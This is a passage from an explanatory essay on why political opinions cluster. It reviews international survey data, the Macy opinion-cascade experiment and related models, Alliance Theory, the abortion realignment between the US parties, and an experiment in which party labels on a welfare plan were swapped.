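Another possible explanation, which Malka and Soto allow, is that engaged people better understand the real historical and philosophical connections between the issues. But if good reasoning revealed these connections, engaged people in poorer countries should find them too, and on the whole they didn't. Causation could also run the other way. A voter whose opinions match a party's positions has a party to support, and may find politics more interesting for that reason. A traditionalist who wants a large welfare state may find no party that fits and lose interest. Surveys that interview each person once can't rule this out.

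### How far to trust the answers

Three of the five opinions are measured by one question each, and the other two, which average two questions each, are also noisy. Within a typical sample, answers to the two welfare questions correlated at only 0.22, and answers to the two sexual morality questions at 0.41. If each pair is treated as two imperfect measures of one attitude, the welfare score has a reliability of about 0.36 and the sexual morality score about 0.58. By the formula applied to Converse's data, the measured correlation between the two scores would then be slightly less than half the true one. Correcting for this would change the average from −0.027 to about −0.06, still very small. Random error also cannot turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

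People who always tick high numbers would create a spurious negative correlation between liberal views on abortion and on welfare, because a high number is the liberal answer on the abortion scale and the conservative one on the welfare scales. On the business ownership scale, however, a high number means more government ownership, so the same habit would create a spurious positive correlation. The average correlation with sexual morality was still negative (−0.023), so careless answering is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

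The data are also old. The latest American sample is from 2011, before the largest jump in the clustering of American opinions. Malka and colleagues could not measure features of party systems, such as the number of parties or how far apart they stand. They present their explanation based on economic development as a working hypothesis.

### Surveys since 2013

The largest newer test is Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman's *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026). They combined twelve international survey programs with national election studies from 17 countries, and used the questions that different surveys share to place 2.13 million people, all interviewed since 2013, on common scales. In the 96 countries where they could compare social and economic views, the median correlation between the two was +0.01, and the correlation was positive in 52 percent of countries. They calculated that correcting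 for survey error would make the correlations about two fifths larger, which would still leave the median near zero.

The protection pattern is weaker here than in the older data, since about as many countries had negative correlations as positive ones. Seven countries had correlations below −0.10, and five of them are post-communist European countries. Hungary's was the lowest, at −0.16. Another 24 countries were above +0.1. The United States had the highest correlation, at +0.54, followed by Canada (+0.48), the Netherlands (+0.37) and Pakistan (+0.29). Pakistan's position counts somewhat against the idea that the package is specific to rich countries.

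The American figure depends heavily on which surveys it includes. Among Americans whose surveys also asked about political interest, the correlation was only +0.01 for the least interested third and +0.31 for the most interested third. The economic scale is also shaky, because only five economic questions link the national election studies to the international surveys, and answers to the economic questions didn't correlate with one another in Africa as they did elsewhere.

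The words "left" and "right" also mean less outside the West. *Left-Right Identities and Political Preferences* (Keskintürk 2025) compared where people in 78 countries placed themselves on a left–right scale with their answers to fourteen questions about economics and culture. In most countries the relationship was very weak, and on some questions it was reversed. The few countries with a strong relationship were Western, including the United States. *The organization of political belief networks* (Keskintürk 2022) found that people's opinions were more tightly connected in countries with well-institutionalized political parties. This fits the view that parties teach people which opinions go together, though stable parties might also be easier to sustain where people's opinions are tightly connected.

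Ibrahim and colleagues report one result that the teaching view doesn't predict. In the ten countries where social and economic views went together most reliably, the correlation rose from +0.12 among the least politically interested third to +0.28 among the most interested. In the other countries it stayed near zero at every level of interest. If people who follow politics learn whatever package their country offers, the correlation should also rise with interest for whichever two subjects divide that country most, such as social liberalism and commitment to democracy. Across 71 countries, views on those two subjects did go together (a median of +0.16), but no more among interested people than among uninterested ones. The test is imperfect because the subjects that divide the public aren't always the ones that parties compete over. In the 121 countries with data on both, the same subject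 most divided the parties and the public only 45 percent of the time.

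## An experiment in which separate populations formed party lines from scratch

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show whether American opinions could have clustered differently. A better test would put one population through the same controversies several times and see whether the parties always ended up on the same sides. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) did this on a small scale in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, with 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans.

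Macy and colleagues borrowed the design from Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in several separate "worlds". Some songs that became hits in one world were among the least popular in another. Macy and colleagues replaced the songs with twenty political and cultural statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, a ban on cryptocurrencies and whether life will be better in a hundred years. They pretested statements to find ones on which people had few settled opinions, though none was completely free of a party lean.

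The main version, with 2,271 people, looked like a survey about possible future controversies. Participants gave their party, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to ten worlds of about 230 people each. In two worlds, people answered without seeing how others had answered. In the other eight, each statement's color showed which party had been more likely to agree with it so far, with blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple for no difference. Participants didn't see how big the gap was or know that other worlds existed.

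### How an issue picks up a party

Suppose one of the statements, invented here as an example, is that cities should replace street names with numbers. The first person to answer is a Democrat who got lost last week and agrees. The second is a Republican who likes the old names and disagrees. From then on the statement appears in blue. The third person, a Democrat who has never thought about street names, takes the color as a hint and agrees. A Republican with equally little interest takes the same hint and disagrees.

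After twenty answers, perhaps seven of the ten Democrats and four of the ten Republicans agree. Several people have ignored the hint, but the statement still looks as blue as it would if the parties were 90 points apart. Only a run of people who go against their party could turn it red, and the more people have already answered, the longer the run must be.

In another population, the first Democrat to arrive loves the old names and the first Republican delivers parcels. The same process then runs in the other direction, and the statement becomes a Republican position. Sociologists call this an opinion cascade. Each answer depends partly on earlier ones, so the earliest answers have a disproportionate influence.

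Once opinions divide by party, they cluster almost automatically. If support for robot lawyers also becomes a mostly Democratic position in the first world, supporters of numbered streets there will tend to support robot lawyers too, because most of them are Democrats. An outsider might guess that a love of efficiency explained both opinions.

### Opposite sides in different worlds

In the worlds where people could see which way the parties leaned, 62 percent of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, compared with 51 percent in the two worlds where they couldn't. That modest difference in individual answers produced much bigger differences between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement was 29 percentage points when they could see the parties'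 leanings and 10 when they couldn't. Among everyone else, the gap was 21 points when they could and 8 when they couldn't.

In one world, most Republicans supported the statements about great books, obedience and gas engines and most Democrats opposed them, while the positions were reversed on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. The parties' positions combined differently in other worlds. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it in one world, but the reverse happened in four others.

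Thirteen of the 20 issues switched sides between worlds, with Democrats keener on the statement in at least one world and Republicans keener in at least one other. Macy and colleagues also compared every pair of the eight worlds on every issue, 560 comparisons in all, and the party more likely to agree changed in 49 percent of them. Knowing which party favored a statement in one world was therefore no better than a coin toss for guessing which favored it in another. (The count of 13 must leave out narrow leads. If seven issues had never changed sides at all, the second figure couldn't have been higher than 37 percent.)

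Some of this variation is due to chance in who ended up in which world. With about 115 people from each party per world, chance alone would make the party gap on an issue differ by roughly 7 points between two worlds, but the average difference was 28 points.

The links between issues were just as unstable. Of the 190 pairs of statements, 129 were clearly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds. But the correlations in one world explained, on average, only 3 percent of the variation in the correlations in another. Support for banning cryptocurrencies was negatively correlated with optimism about the next hundred years in two worlds (−0.23 and −0.18) and positively correlated with it in a third (+0.20). So opinions on unrelated subjects can come to predict one another, much as they do in real surveys, without a common value or a leader linking them.

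The party gap among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67. The statement's lean in the two worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, probably because 0.18 is the square of 0.43.

A second version of the experiment, with 2,310 people, reversed that ranking. Participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. Before predicting, those who saw the party lean picked the most likely reason for it from three options (ideology, history or popularity), and they gave their own opinion last. Macy and colleagues expected the game to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it, because 38 percent of the predictions went against the lean on the screen. The statement's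 lean in the uninfluenced worlds now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42). Party lines still formed and still differed between worlds, but they differed less. Thinking briefly about why a party might like an idea apparently gave the idea's content more weight.

### When an accidental lead lasts

Music Lab's hits may have been less arbitrary than they seemed. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed the data and found that the worlds with influence were slowly converging on the results of the world without it. *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) reports a new experiment in which van de Rijt let the trials run longer, and the better option eventually won every time. Van de Rijt argues that many people may follow the crowd, but a substantial number still choose what is best, and their choices move the totals back toward the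 better option.

Macy and colleagues looked for the same drift and found none across the first, middle and last thirds of participants, though they couldn't rule it out over a longer run. They had also designed the experiment to prevent it. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song moved it up the charts a little for the next visitor, whereas the color shown to Macy's participants didn't weaken when a few people went against it.

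The most important follow-up, by Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, works out when an accidental lead should last. (Van de Rijt is one of the team.) Take two options, A and B, and let *d* be the advantage B has on its own merits. If the two are equally popular, and 45 percent of people then choose A and 55 percent choose B, *d* is 0.10. Let *M* be the jump in A's chance of being chosen when A goes from just behind to just ahead. The theorem is that an accidental lead for A can last indefinitely if

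*M* > *d*

If *M* is 0.20, then 35 percent of people choose A when it is narrowly behind and 55 percent when it is narrowly ahead, which is enough to keep it ahead. If *M* were only 0.05, people would choose A 47.5 percent of the time even when it was narrowly ahead, and the lead would soon disappear. With *M* at 0.20 and *d* at 0.10, the predicted chance that the weaker option wins permanently is at least 13 percent.

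Gelastopoulos and colleagues then re-examined three experiments, including the survey version of Macy's and van de Rijt's new one. The weaker option won at least once on 28 of the 29 questions that met the condition, but on only 5 of the 26 that didn't. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions were mostly matters of taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred, and participants saw the actual numbers. The weaker option still lost when it was given a false head start of about 110 choices to 10. In Macy's experiment, on 19 of the 20 issues, the party less inclined to support a statement on its own merits ended up more inclined to support it in at least one world, counting any lead.

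The comparison supports Macy's result but also shows how much it depends on the design. Because participants saw only a color, a one-point lead looked the same as a fifty-point lead. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, since people usually know which party backs a policy but not by how much. That seems right for most voters on most issues. The size of *d* matters more. The researchers chose statements with little natural appeal to either party, and an issue that touches something one party's voters already care about should be much harder to tip.

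No direct replication with new participants seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) reports related experiments in which people saw charts of group opinion on public policies, with randomly varied levels of support. Their own answers moved toward the opinions shown, which could push the parties further apart. The experiments included gun policy, on which most Americans already have a view, so this influence isn't limited to obscure subjects.

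### Factions without parties

The philosophers James Owen Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor used a computer simulation to show that linked opinions can also arise among people who have no party to follow and want only to find the truth. *Comment on endogenous epistemic factionalization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses their simulation.

The simulated people, or agents, face several unrelated questions, each about whether a new method works better than a familiar one. Each agent starts with some degree of confidence in each new method. In every round, the agents who think a new method is probably better try it several times and report their successes and failures to the others. Agents who think it is worse stay with the old method, so they learn more about the new one only from others' reports.

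Under Weatherall and O'Connor's rule, an agent's trust in a report depends on how far the agent's opinions are from the reporter's on all the questions taken together. If they agree on everything, the agent accepts the report completely and updates by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The further apart their opinions are, the smaller the share of that update the agent makes, and beyond a certain distance it makes none.

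Suppose the new method succeeds either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and the agent thinks the two rates equally likely. The agent then receives a report of seven successes in ten tries. If the agent fully trusts the reporter, its confidence that the higher rate is correct rises from 50 to about 84 percent. With half trust it rises to 67 percent, and with no trust it stays at 50.

Suppose one question is about a fertilizer and the other about a painkiller. An agent whose first trials of the fertilizer happen to go badly comes to doubt it. Because it now disagrees with agents who believe in the fertilizer, it discounts their reports on both products, including the fertilizer reports that could have corrected its mistake. It still listens to others who doubt the fertilizer, so it drifts toward their view of the painkiller. If distrust is strong enough, the population can split into opposed camps,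 and an agent's opinion on one question then predicts its opinion on the other.

Agreement on other questions plays the role here that party played in Macy's experiment. Macy's earlier paper, *A Structural Learning Model of Cultural Polarization*, describes a similar result with agents who copy those like them and avoid the rest. In the runs it describes, ten traits began at random and all 45 pairs became highly correlated, in entirely arbitrary directions.

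Simulations like this show that a process could produce clusters of opinions, but not that it produced the ones in American politics. Weatherall and O'Connor's result depends on agents who distrust people on one subject because of disagreements on another. Some philosophers defend that habit as reasonable, but in the simulation it keeps agents from using honest evidence that would have corrected them.

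### From robot lawyers to real politics

Macy and colleagues offer cascades as an explanation for *newly emerging* divisions, and say that religious, cultural and ideological commitments obviously shape opinions on issues like abortion. A 2019 column in The Philadelphia Inquirer went further, suggesting that early visible popularity might be the real reason for Donald Trump's election and for Republican views on immigration.

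Even for new issues, the experiment left out most of politics. Participants didn't talk to each other, saw no news or campaigns, and had nothing at stake in their answers. Macy and colleagues argue that these omissions probably made social influence weaker than it is in life, which is plausible for conversation and campaigning. The lack of stakes could easily have had the opposite effect, since a bored participant may just click whatever matches the color. Each person answered each question once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone still held the opinion a week later.

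The COVID-19 pandemic is probably the closest real case. *Ideological polarization during a pandemic* points out that either side's principles could have justified supporting or opposing strict rules. Conservatives could have supported them in the name of order or opposed them in the name of economic freedom. The left could have supported them to protect vulnerable people or opposed them as limits on movement and cultural life.

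Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, model how such an issue might split two parties that start in complete agreement. Their agents want to act like their own party and unlike the other one. Suppose the parties are equal in size and 80 percent of each wear masks. If the wish to match their own party is stronger, everyone ends up wearing a mask. If the wish to differ from the other party is stronger, mask-wearing falls to half in both parties. That balance is unstable, and a small chance difference between the parties can grow until all of one party wear masks and none of the other do. We can't tell from Macy's data which wish was stronger, because Democrats who saw a blue statement learned both that their own side was keener and that Republicans were less so.

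Who happens to speak first does not explain every partisan difference outside the laboratory either. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) attributes the most extreme links between politics and lifestyle on Facebook to demographic differences between the two sides.

Outside the experiment, the early movers are also rarely ten strangers. When Richard Nixon imposed wage and price controls in 1971, rank-and-file Republicans abruptly changed their minds about them, an example Macy and colleagues take from Zaller. A president has advisers, donors and allies to satisfy, so Nixon's decision was much less random than a stranger's first click. But Republicans who knew little about price controls learned their party's position in much the same way as participants who saw a color change on a screen.

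## Abortion, attitudes to Muslims and the alliances within American parties

The allies a politician has to satisfy are mostly groups, such as churches, unions and gun owners. Alliance Theory uses these groups to explain why a party's supporters hold the opinions they do. Pinsof (2018), in *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology*, gives an early full version of the theory, starting from animal behavior. Baboons, dolphins and hyenas form alliances because two animals are stronger than one. Pinsof argues that humans evolved to do the same, and that they use the same instincts when they pick a side in politics.

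People choose allies partly by similarity, since it is easier to cooperate with someone who shares their habits and beliefs. They also prefer people who are useful to them and people who have the same friends and enemies. Shared enemies can bring together groups with little else in common. For example, an atheist who votes Republican because of gun laws might start siding with evangelical Christians, who oppose the same Democrats, in disputes about school prayer. Politicians encourage such alliances by promising things to several groups at once. Liberals and conservatives both know roughly which groups belong to which side. In one study Pinsof cites, they rated how liberal or conservative various groups were, and their ratings correlated at 0.97.

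### Excuses for friends

Once people have chosen allies, they argue for them, and Pinsof describes several ways these arguments are biased. People play down the harm their allies do and play up the harm their allies suffer. They credit their allies' successes to talent or effort and blame their failures on circumstances.

Even slight allegiances can produce these habits in a laboratory. Researchers asked people to read a story about someone who wronged another person and then retell it. Those told to identify with the wrongdoer made the kind of excuses that real wrongdoers make. In another experiment, people learned that a stranger had scored well on a quiz. They tended to attribute the score to intelligence if they expected to be the stranger's partner in a trivia game, and to an easy quiz if they expected to be opponents.

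Pinsof sees the same habits in opinion polls. In a 2009 Pew survey, 34 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans said that atheists face a lot of discrimination. For evangelical Christians, the figures were 23 and 41 percent. If liberals simply cared more about discrimination, Democrats should have been more likely than Republicans to see it in both cases.

A party's supporters will therefore need different principles for different allies. The Exploring the Problem Space blog post *Are Political Beliefs the Accidental Byproduct of Political Alliances* quotes examples from Pinsof and colleagues. According to polls, conservatives want more respect for authority but think business owners should disobey regulations they consider unfair. They also want people to be free to express political opinions at work, but object when athletes kneel in protest. Pinsof and colleagues conclude that,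 for the most part, no moral principle unites a party's beliefs.

Some of Pinsof's evidence is less damaging to moral principles than this suggests. Liberals usually show more compassion for people on welfare than conservatives do. But when researchers described a particular recipient as clearly unlucky, or as clearly lazy, the difference between the two sides became statistically insignificant. So both sides seem to agree that help should go to people who can't help themselves, and to disagree about how many of the poor fit that description. This shared principle can't explain why they disagree, but it does affect what each side has to argue.

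### Equal prices for whom?

One of Pinsof's main pieces of evidence that support for equality depends on who benefits is an insurance experiment published in 2000. Undergraduates read about an executive deciding whether to insure homes in six towns. In three of them, 10 percent of houses suffered fire or burglary damage each year, compared with less than 1 percent in the others. Some students read that the risky towns were 85 percent Black, some that they were 85 percent white, and some read nothing about race. The students then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that the executive should charge the same price everywhere.

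Liberal students' average agreement with equal prices was 6.6 when the risky towns were mostly Black, 4.8 when race wasn't mentioned and 4.5 when the towns were mostly white. Conservatives agreed less, and the towns' racial makeup made no significant difference to their answers. The gap between the two groups was therefore large when equal prices helped Black homeowners and small when they helped white ones.

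The result supports Alliance Theory less than it first appears to. The researchers classified the students by their answers to questions about race, such as whether Black Americans have gotten less than they deserve. The "liberals" were therefore the students most sympathetic to Black Americans, so it is not surprising that they objected most to a policy that hurt Black Americans. The conservatives' responses are a bigger problem for the theory. If white people are their allies, conservatives should have favored equal prices more when the risky towns were white, but they did not.

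The liberals' answers also fit the principle that companies shouldn't add to the burdens of people who have long suffered discrimination. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the risk figures, but they said that using the figures would be wrong even if they were accurate. People who only wanted to win the argument for an ally would presumably have disputed the figures too.

A companion experiment supports Pinsof better. Students played insurance agents and set a price for a homeowner in a risky area, knowing that they could charge everyone the same rate instead. They then learned that 70 percent of the people in that area were Black. Of the 52 liberals, 27 lowered the price they had based on risk, compared with 2 of the 48 conservatives.

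### Confusing one Democrat with another

If people treat parties as alliances, they should keep track of who supports which party without being asked to. Psychologists can test this using memory mistakes. Participants see photographs of people, each paired with a statement, and then take a surprise test of who said what. If there are four Democrats and four Republicans, three of the seven wrong answers for any statement are people from the real speaker's party, so random mistakes would stay within the party 43 percent of the time. Someone whose mistakes stay within the party much more often than that has been sorting the speakers by party, perhaps without noticing.

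Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, used this kind of measure and found that people sorted speakers by party, even though the speakers weren't openly cooperating or fighting. When each party's supporters were racially mixed, so that race gave no clue to party, participants sorted speakers by race much less than usual. Psychologists had failed for decades to reduce sorting by race, until a 2001 experiment with racially mixed basketball teams succeeded.

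Pietraszewski and colleagues propose that people notice race because it often helps them guess who will side with whom, and that they rely on race less when party is a better guide. Party should not have the same effect on sex or age, which people notice for other reasons. As expected, people sorted others by sex or age as strongly as before when the sexes or ages were mixed within each party. This rules out the possibility that a party label simply distracts people from everything else.

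These experiments are good evidence that people think of parties as sides. But they tested what people remember about others, not Alliance Theory's further claim that people adopt opinions to help their side. A person could keep track of the sides and still choose between them on principle.

### How abortion changed sides

Abortion is a useful test because the parties' voters have swapped relative positions on it. Catholic liberal Democrats built much of the early movement against abortion, arguing in terms of rights. *Abortion* (Adams 1997) scored about 30,000 people interviewed between 1972 and 1994 for the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The scores came from six questions about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in a particular situation, such as after a rape or because she was too poor for another child. Until the late 1980s, the average Republican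 was more in favor of legal abortion than the average Democrat.

The table gives the percentage of each group who identified as Democrats minus the percentage who identified as Republicans. "Pro-choice" people said yes to all six questions, "moderates" to between three and five, and "pro-life" people to fewer than three.

| Year | Pro-life | Moderate | Pro-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | +34.8 | +28.9 | +14.4 |
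| 1976 | +26.8 | +21.3 | +18.5 |
| 1980 | +16.0 | +17.9 | +13.5 |
| 1984 | +16.8 | +11.4 | +9.2 |
| 1988 | −3.3 | +10.5 | +17.4 |
| 1992 | −17.7 | +9.8 | +15.5 |

Democrats' lead shrank by 19 points among moderates, which suggests that they were losing ground for reasons unrelated to abortion. Compared with that decline, their 52-point loss among pro-life people and one-point gain among pro-choice people are both signs of sorting. Voting shifted before party identification did. In 1984, pro-life people favored Ronald Reagan by 28 points but were still more likely to call themselves Democrats.

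Other data give a slightly different date for the crossover. History News Network's *Edsall* quotes figures from Abramowitz in which Democrats were already six points more pro-choice than Republicans in 1984. The gap was small then on either measure and has grown a great deal since.

### Did the voters follow?

Adams calls this process an "issue evolution", a term from the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson for the way an issue can transform the parties over decades. They had described it in racial politics, where Republicans were once the more liberal party. Adams argues that the change on abortion began with politicians and spread to voters.

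Adams counted 176 votes on abortion in Congress between 1973 and 1994. Until 1979, Republican senators split over abortion in about the same proportion as Democrats in the House. By 1994, more than 80 percent of Democrats' votes were pro-choice and a similar share of Republicans' votes were pro-life. Individual members rarely changed sides. New members replaced old ones, and Adams suggests that a small advantage for pro-life Republicans and pro-choice Democrats at each election would have added up over time. Interviews with Republican officials and pollsters support part of this explanation, since pro-life groups had organized against pro-choice candidates in Republican primaries. In *From Personal to Partisan*, Karol and Thurston use the case of California's legislature to argue that politicians' own backgrounds may come to matter less as parties build ties with interest groups.

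The argument that politicians led voters depends on the direction of the change. Democrats in Congress were more pro-choice than Republicans throughout the period, but for most of it Democratic voters were less pro-choice than Republican voters. If politicians had been copying their own voters, Democrats in Congress should have become more pro-life. Instead they became more pro-choice, and Democratic voters eventually became more pro-choice than Republican voters too. Years with bigger changes in Congress also tended to have bigger changes among voters (a correlation of 0.40). Adams had only about twenty years of data, too few to test statistically which group changed first, and acknowledges that activists may have moved the politicians.

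Public opinion on abortion as a whole barely moved, but that doesn't show whether voters changed their party or their view of abortion. Adams took it to mean that most had changed party. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each are pro-choice. If 20 pro-life Democrats swap places with 20 pro-choice Republicans, the Democrats become 70 percent pro-choice and the Republicans 30 percent. If nobody changes party, but 20 Democrats become pro-choice and 20 Republicans become pro-life, the result is the same. In both cases, half the public is still pro-choice. According to PsyPost's *Study sheds light on the truth behind the deceptive stability of abortion*, opinion looks stable partly because the shifts among Democrats and Republicans cancel out.

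Repeated interviews with the same people support Adams at least in part. *Do Abortion Attitudes Lead to Party Switching?* followed people from 1982 to 1997 and found that pro-life Democrats and pro-choice Republicans tended to change parties. Others probably changed their minds about abortion. Smerconish's *How Abortion Became One of the Most Polarizing Issues in America* suggests that more educated people, who follow politics more closely, made both kinds of change.

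The party switchers are hard to explain with a simple version of Alliance Theory, because they kept a moral conviction and gave up an alliance. They may also have helped produce clustering on other issues. A pro-life Democrat who became a Republican over abortion would then have heard more from Republicans about taxes and guns, and had more reason to listen.

### Was the link already there?

The political scientist Neil O'Brian thinks voters had more to do with the parties' split over abortion. His *Before Reagan* (2019) finds that by 1970, before the parties split, people who opposed abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, the Vietnam War and feminism. By 1972 they were also more likely to vote Republican for president. Racial conservatives and supporters of a strong military were joining the Republican coalition for other reasons, and many of them opposed abortion.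 That gave Republican politicians a reason to oppose it too.

This seems to conflict with Adams's finding that pro-life people were the most Democratic group in 1972. They may have been conservative about race, war and the family but Democratic by habit, region or economic interest. Adams mentions the traditional ties of Southern Baptists to the Democratic Party. The link between abortion views and voting also looks unstable in Adams's data. Richard Nixon won pro-life voters by 19 points in 1972 and pro-choice voters by 17. In 1976, Jimmy Carter, the Democrat, won pro-life voters by 23 points and pro-choice voters by 9.

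The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. Existing links among opinions may explain why the Republicans became the pro-life party. The parties' behavior better explains why voters' party loyalties took until the late 1980s to reflect this. If O'Brian is right, abortion was unlike robot lawyers in Macy's experiment, which either party could have picked up by accident. The alliance of groups within the Republican Party would also be less surprising, since many of their members already agreed with each other.

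O'Brian's evidence doesn't explain why opposition to abortion originally went with conservative views on race. Religion or a general attachment to tradition could be responsible, and either would support the shared-values explanation. Or people may have been thinking about groups.

### Knowing who wants what

Converse found that ordinary Americans linked their opinions most tightly when the questions concerned a group they could easily picture. Elder and O'Brian return to this idea in their 2022 article on social groups as the source of political belief systems. Brandt and Cassario cite that article among the research showing that more people organize their politics around groups than in any other way. Someone who knows which groups back which policies can form a fairly consistent set of opinions without knowing what either party thinks. For example, a person who dislikes feminists and believes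 they want legal abortion, subsidized childcare and stricter harassment laws has a reason to oppose all three.

This would produce clustering without elite cueing, and O'Brian has found some evidence that such clustering can happen. In polls going back to the 1930s, people with conservative views on race also tended to be conservative on most other major issues, including some on which the parties had not yet taken sides. The pattern held even among people who didn't know where the parties stood.

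The 2012 poll on abortion and Afghanistan gave the opposite result, with the pattern appearing only among people who knew the parties' positions. This may be because no social group obviously gains or loses from Obama's handling of a foreign war, so people had only party positions to guide them. Knowing what social groups want could explain why views on abortion, welfare and immigration cluster, while party cues explain much of the rest. The effect of this knowledge is also hard to separate from that of general political knowledge, because people who know what feminists want usually know what Democrats want as well.

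### Conservative in reputation, Democratic at the polls

American Muslims are a useful case for separating alliances from values, because Americans tend to see them as fairly conservative, but they mostly vote for Democrats. Mark Brandt helped develop the view that people dislike groups whose values they believe conflict with their own. That view implies that Democrats should dislike Muslims more than Republicans do, to about the same degree as they dislike the rich and the police. In fact, Republicans dislike Muslims more, by about as much as they dislike labor unions.

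Brandt and Cassario compared the two explanations across 16 groups, including Muslims, feminists, police, Christians and rich people. In the 2016 American National Election Study, respondents rated their feelings toward each group from 0 to 100. For each group, Brandt and Cassario calculated how much dislike rose or fell with each step on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. They then tried to predict these 16 numbers separately from two measures. The first was the group's perceived ideology, meaning how conservative people on Mechanical Turk had rated it. The second was Donald Trump's share of the group's two-party vote, which they took as a sign of which party the group was allied with.

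Both measures predicted the partisan difference in dislike well, with correlations of −0.84 for perceived ideology and −0.81 for vote share. The signs are negative because the more conservative or pro-Trump a group was, the less Republicans disliked it compared with how much Democrats did.

The two measures failed on different groups. Perceived ideology was far off for Muslims and poor people, and vote share was far off for feminists, liberals, Black people, labor unions and rich people. Both Muslims and rich people seemed conservative and mostly voted Democratic in 2016, but only rich people were disliked more by Democrats than by Republicans, as perceived ideology would predict. Vote share came closer for nine groups and perceived ideology for five, with the other two about even.

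When Brandt and Cassario used perceived ideology and voting record together, each still helped predict how far strong Republicans and strong Democrats differ in their dislike of a group. If two groups have the same voting record but people rate one 20 points more conservative on a 100-point scale, the analysis predicts that this partisan gap will differ by about 8 points between them. If the groups have the same perceived ideology but one gave Trump 20 points more of its vote, the predicted difference is about 6 points. With only 16 groups, this second estimate is uncertain, and plausible values range from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

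The measures may not separate values from alliances, either. Alliance theorists themselves have used perceived ideology to map who is allied with whom, while Brandt and Cassario think it mainly reflects a group's presumed beliefs. They point out that groups seen as conservative are also seen as conventional, which isn't a political judgment. Voting records have a different problem, because people can treat a group as an ally only if they have some idea how it votes. Many Democrats may assume that the rich are Republicans, so an alliance theorist could say that rich people are no exception to the theory and that their actual vote is the wrong thing to measure. Republican dislike of Muslims may also have a third cause that has little to do with either explanation, such as fear of terrorism or a feeling that America is a Christian country.

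### Which way the cause runs

Even perfect measures of people's values and alliances wouldn't show which came first. Brandt and Cassario also consider a third possibility, that people's values lead them both to choose certain allies and to dislike certain groups, and the alliance itself has no further effect. Their data can't distinguish these possibilities, because a survey taken at one time would find values, alliances and dislikes lined up in all three cases.

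Pliskin argues that research on cooperation supports a role for values, because people tend to choose partners who share their beliefs. Pinsof partly agrees, since his own account includes similar beliefs among the reasons for choosing an ally. They still disagree about how much values influence opinions once the alliance exists. Pliskin expects this to depend on the belief. Allies should find it hard to change the minds of people who regard something as absolutely wrong, but people may hold other opinions only because their allies do. The voters who changed party over abortion fit the first description. Someone who becomes more sympathetic to a foreign leader because their party's president praises him fits the second, and Republicans' support for Vladimir Putin rose from 12 to 32 percent between 2015 and 2017.

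Studies that follow people over time could help show whether loyalties or values come first, but so far they conflict. Pinsof cites one in which changes in political loyalties came before changes in support for equality, and not the reverse. Pinsof and colleagues acknowledge another in which attitudes to equality came first. They reply that this study measured those attitudes with questions about groups at the bottom of society, which people may answer by thinking of groups they like or dislike. That could be true, but if every value that predicts party loyalty counts as a disguised allegiance, no finding could count against the theory.

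Pinsof's better suggestion is to ask about equality without reference to particular groups. In a survey of 5,522 people, Democratic and Republican voters did not differ in how much equality they preferred when choosing between hypothetical societies. When asked about the ideal distribution of wealth in the United States, Democrats wanted more equality. Alliance Theory predicts this, though people may also reasonably want different things for a real country with a particular history than for an imaginary one.

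Experiments can separate the causes by giving people invented information about a group or candidate and varying its values independently of its allies. Brandt and Cassario mention an experiment by Hui Bai in which shared ideology usually affected people's support for a candidate more than shared party did. They suggest it as a model for testing Alliance Theory, though such a test would also need to vary the groups allied with the candidate's supporters.

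## The same policy under swapped party labels

Experiments with invented material can also separate a policy from the party that backs it. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed American college students a fake newspaper report on a proposed state welfare plan. Inventing the report let Cohen change the plan, the party behind it, or both.

The generous version of the plan gave a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, along with full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, and two years of community college tuition. The strict version gave $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and no other benefits. No real American program was more generous than the first version or stricter than the second. In half of the reports, 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan,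 and in the other half the percentages were reversed. Each report also quoted a politician from each party.

Cohen wanted committed partisans. The 48 liberals were strong Democrats who favored welfare, and the 31 conservatives were strong Republicans who generally opposed it. They all believed they were in a study of memory, and they rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). These were the average ratings:

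| | Democrats back the plan | Republicans back the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, strict plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, strict plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Swapping the party label changed liberals' average rating by 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8 on a seven-point scale. Changing the plan itself made little difference to either group's average, and Cohen concludes that the label eliminated the persuasive effect of the plan's content. But liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.2 points when Republicans backed it and the strict plan by half a point when Democrats backed it, so some of their apparent indifference comes from averaging two opposite preferences. The highest rating, 6.13, came from conservatives judging the generous plan with Republican support.

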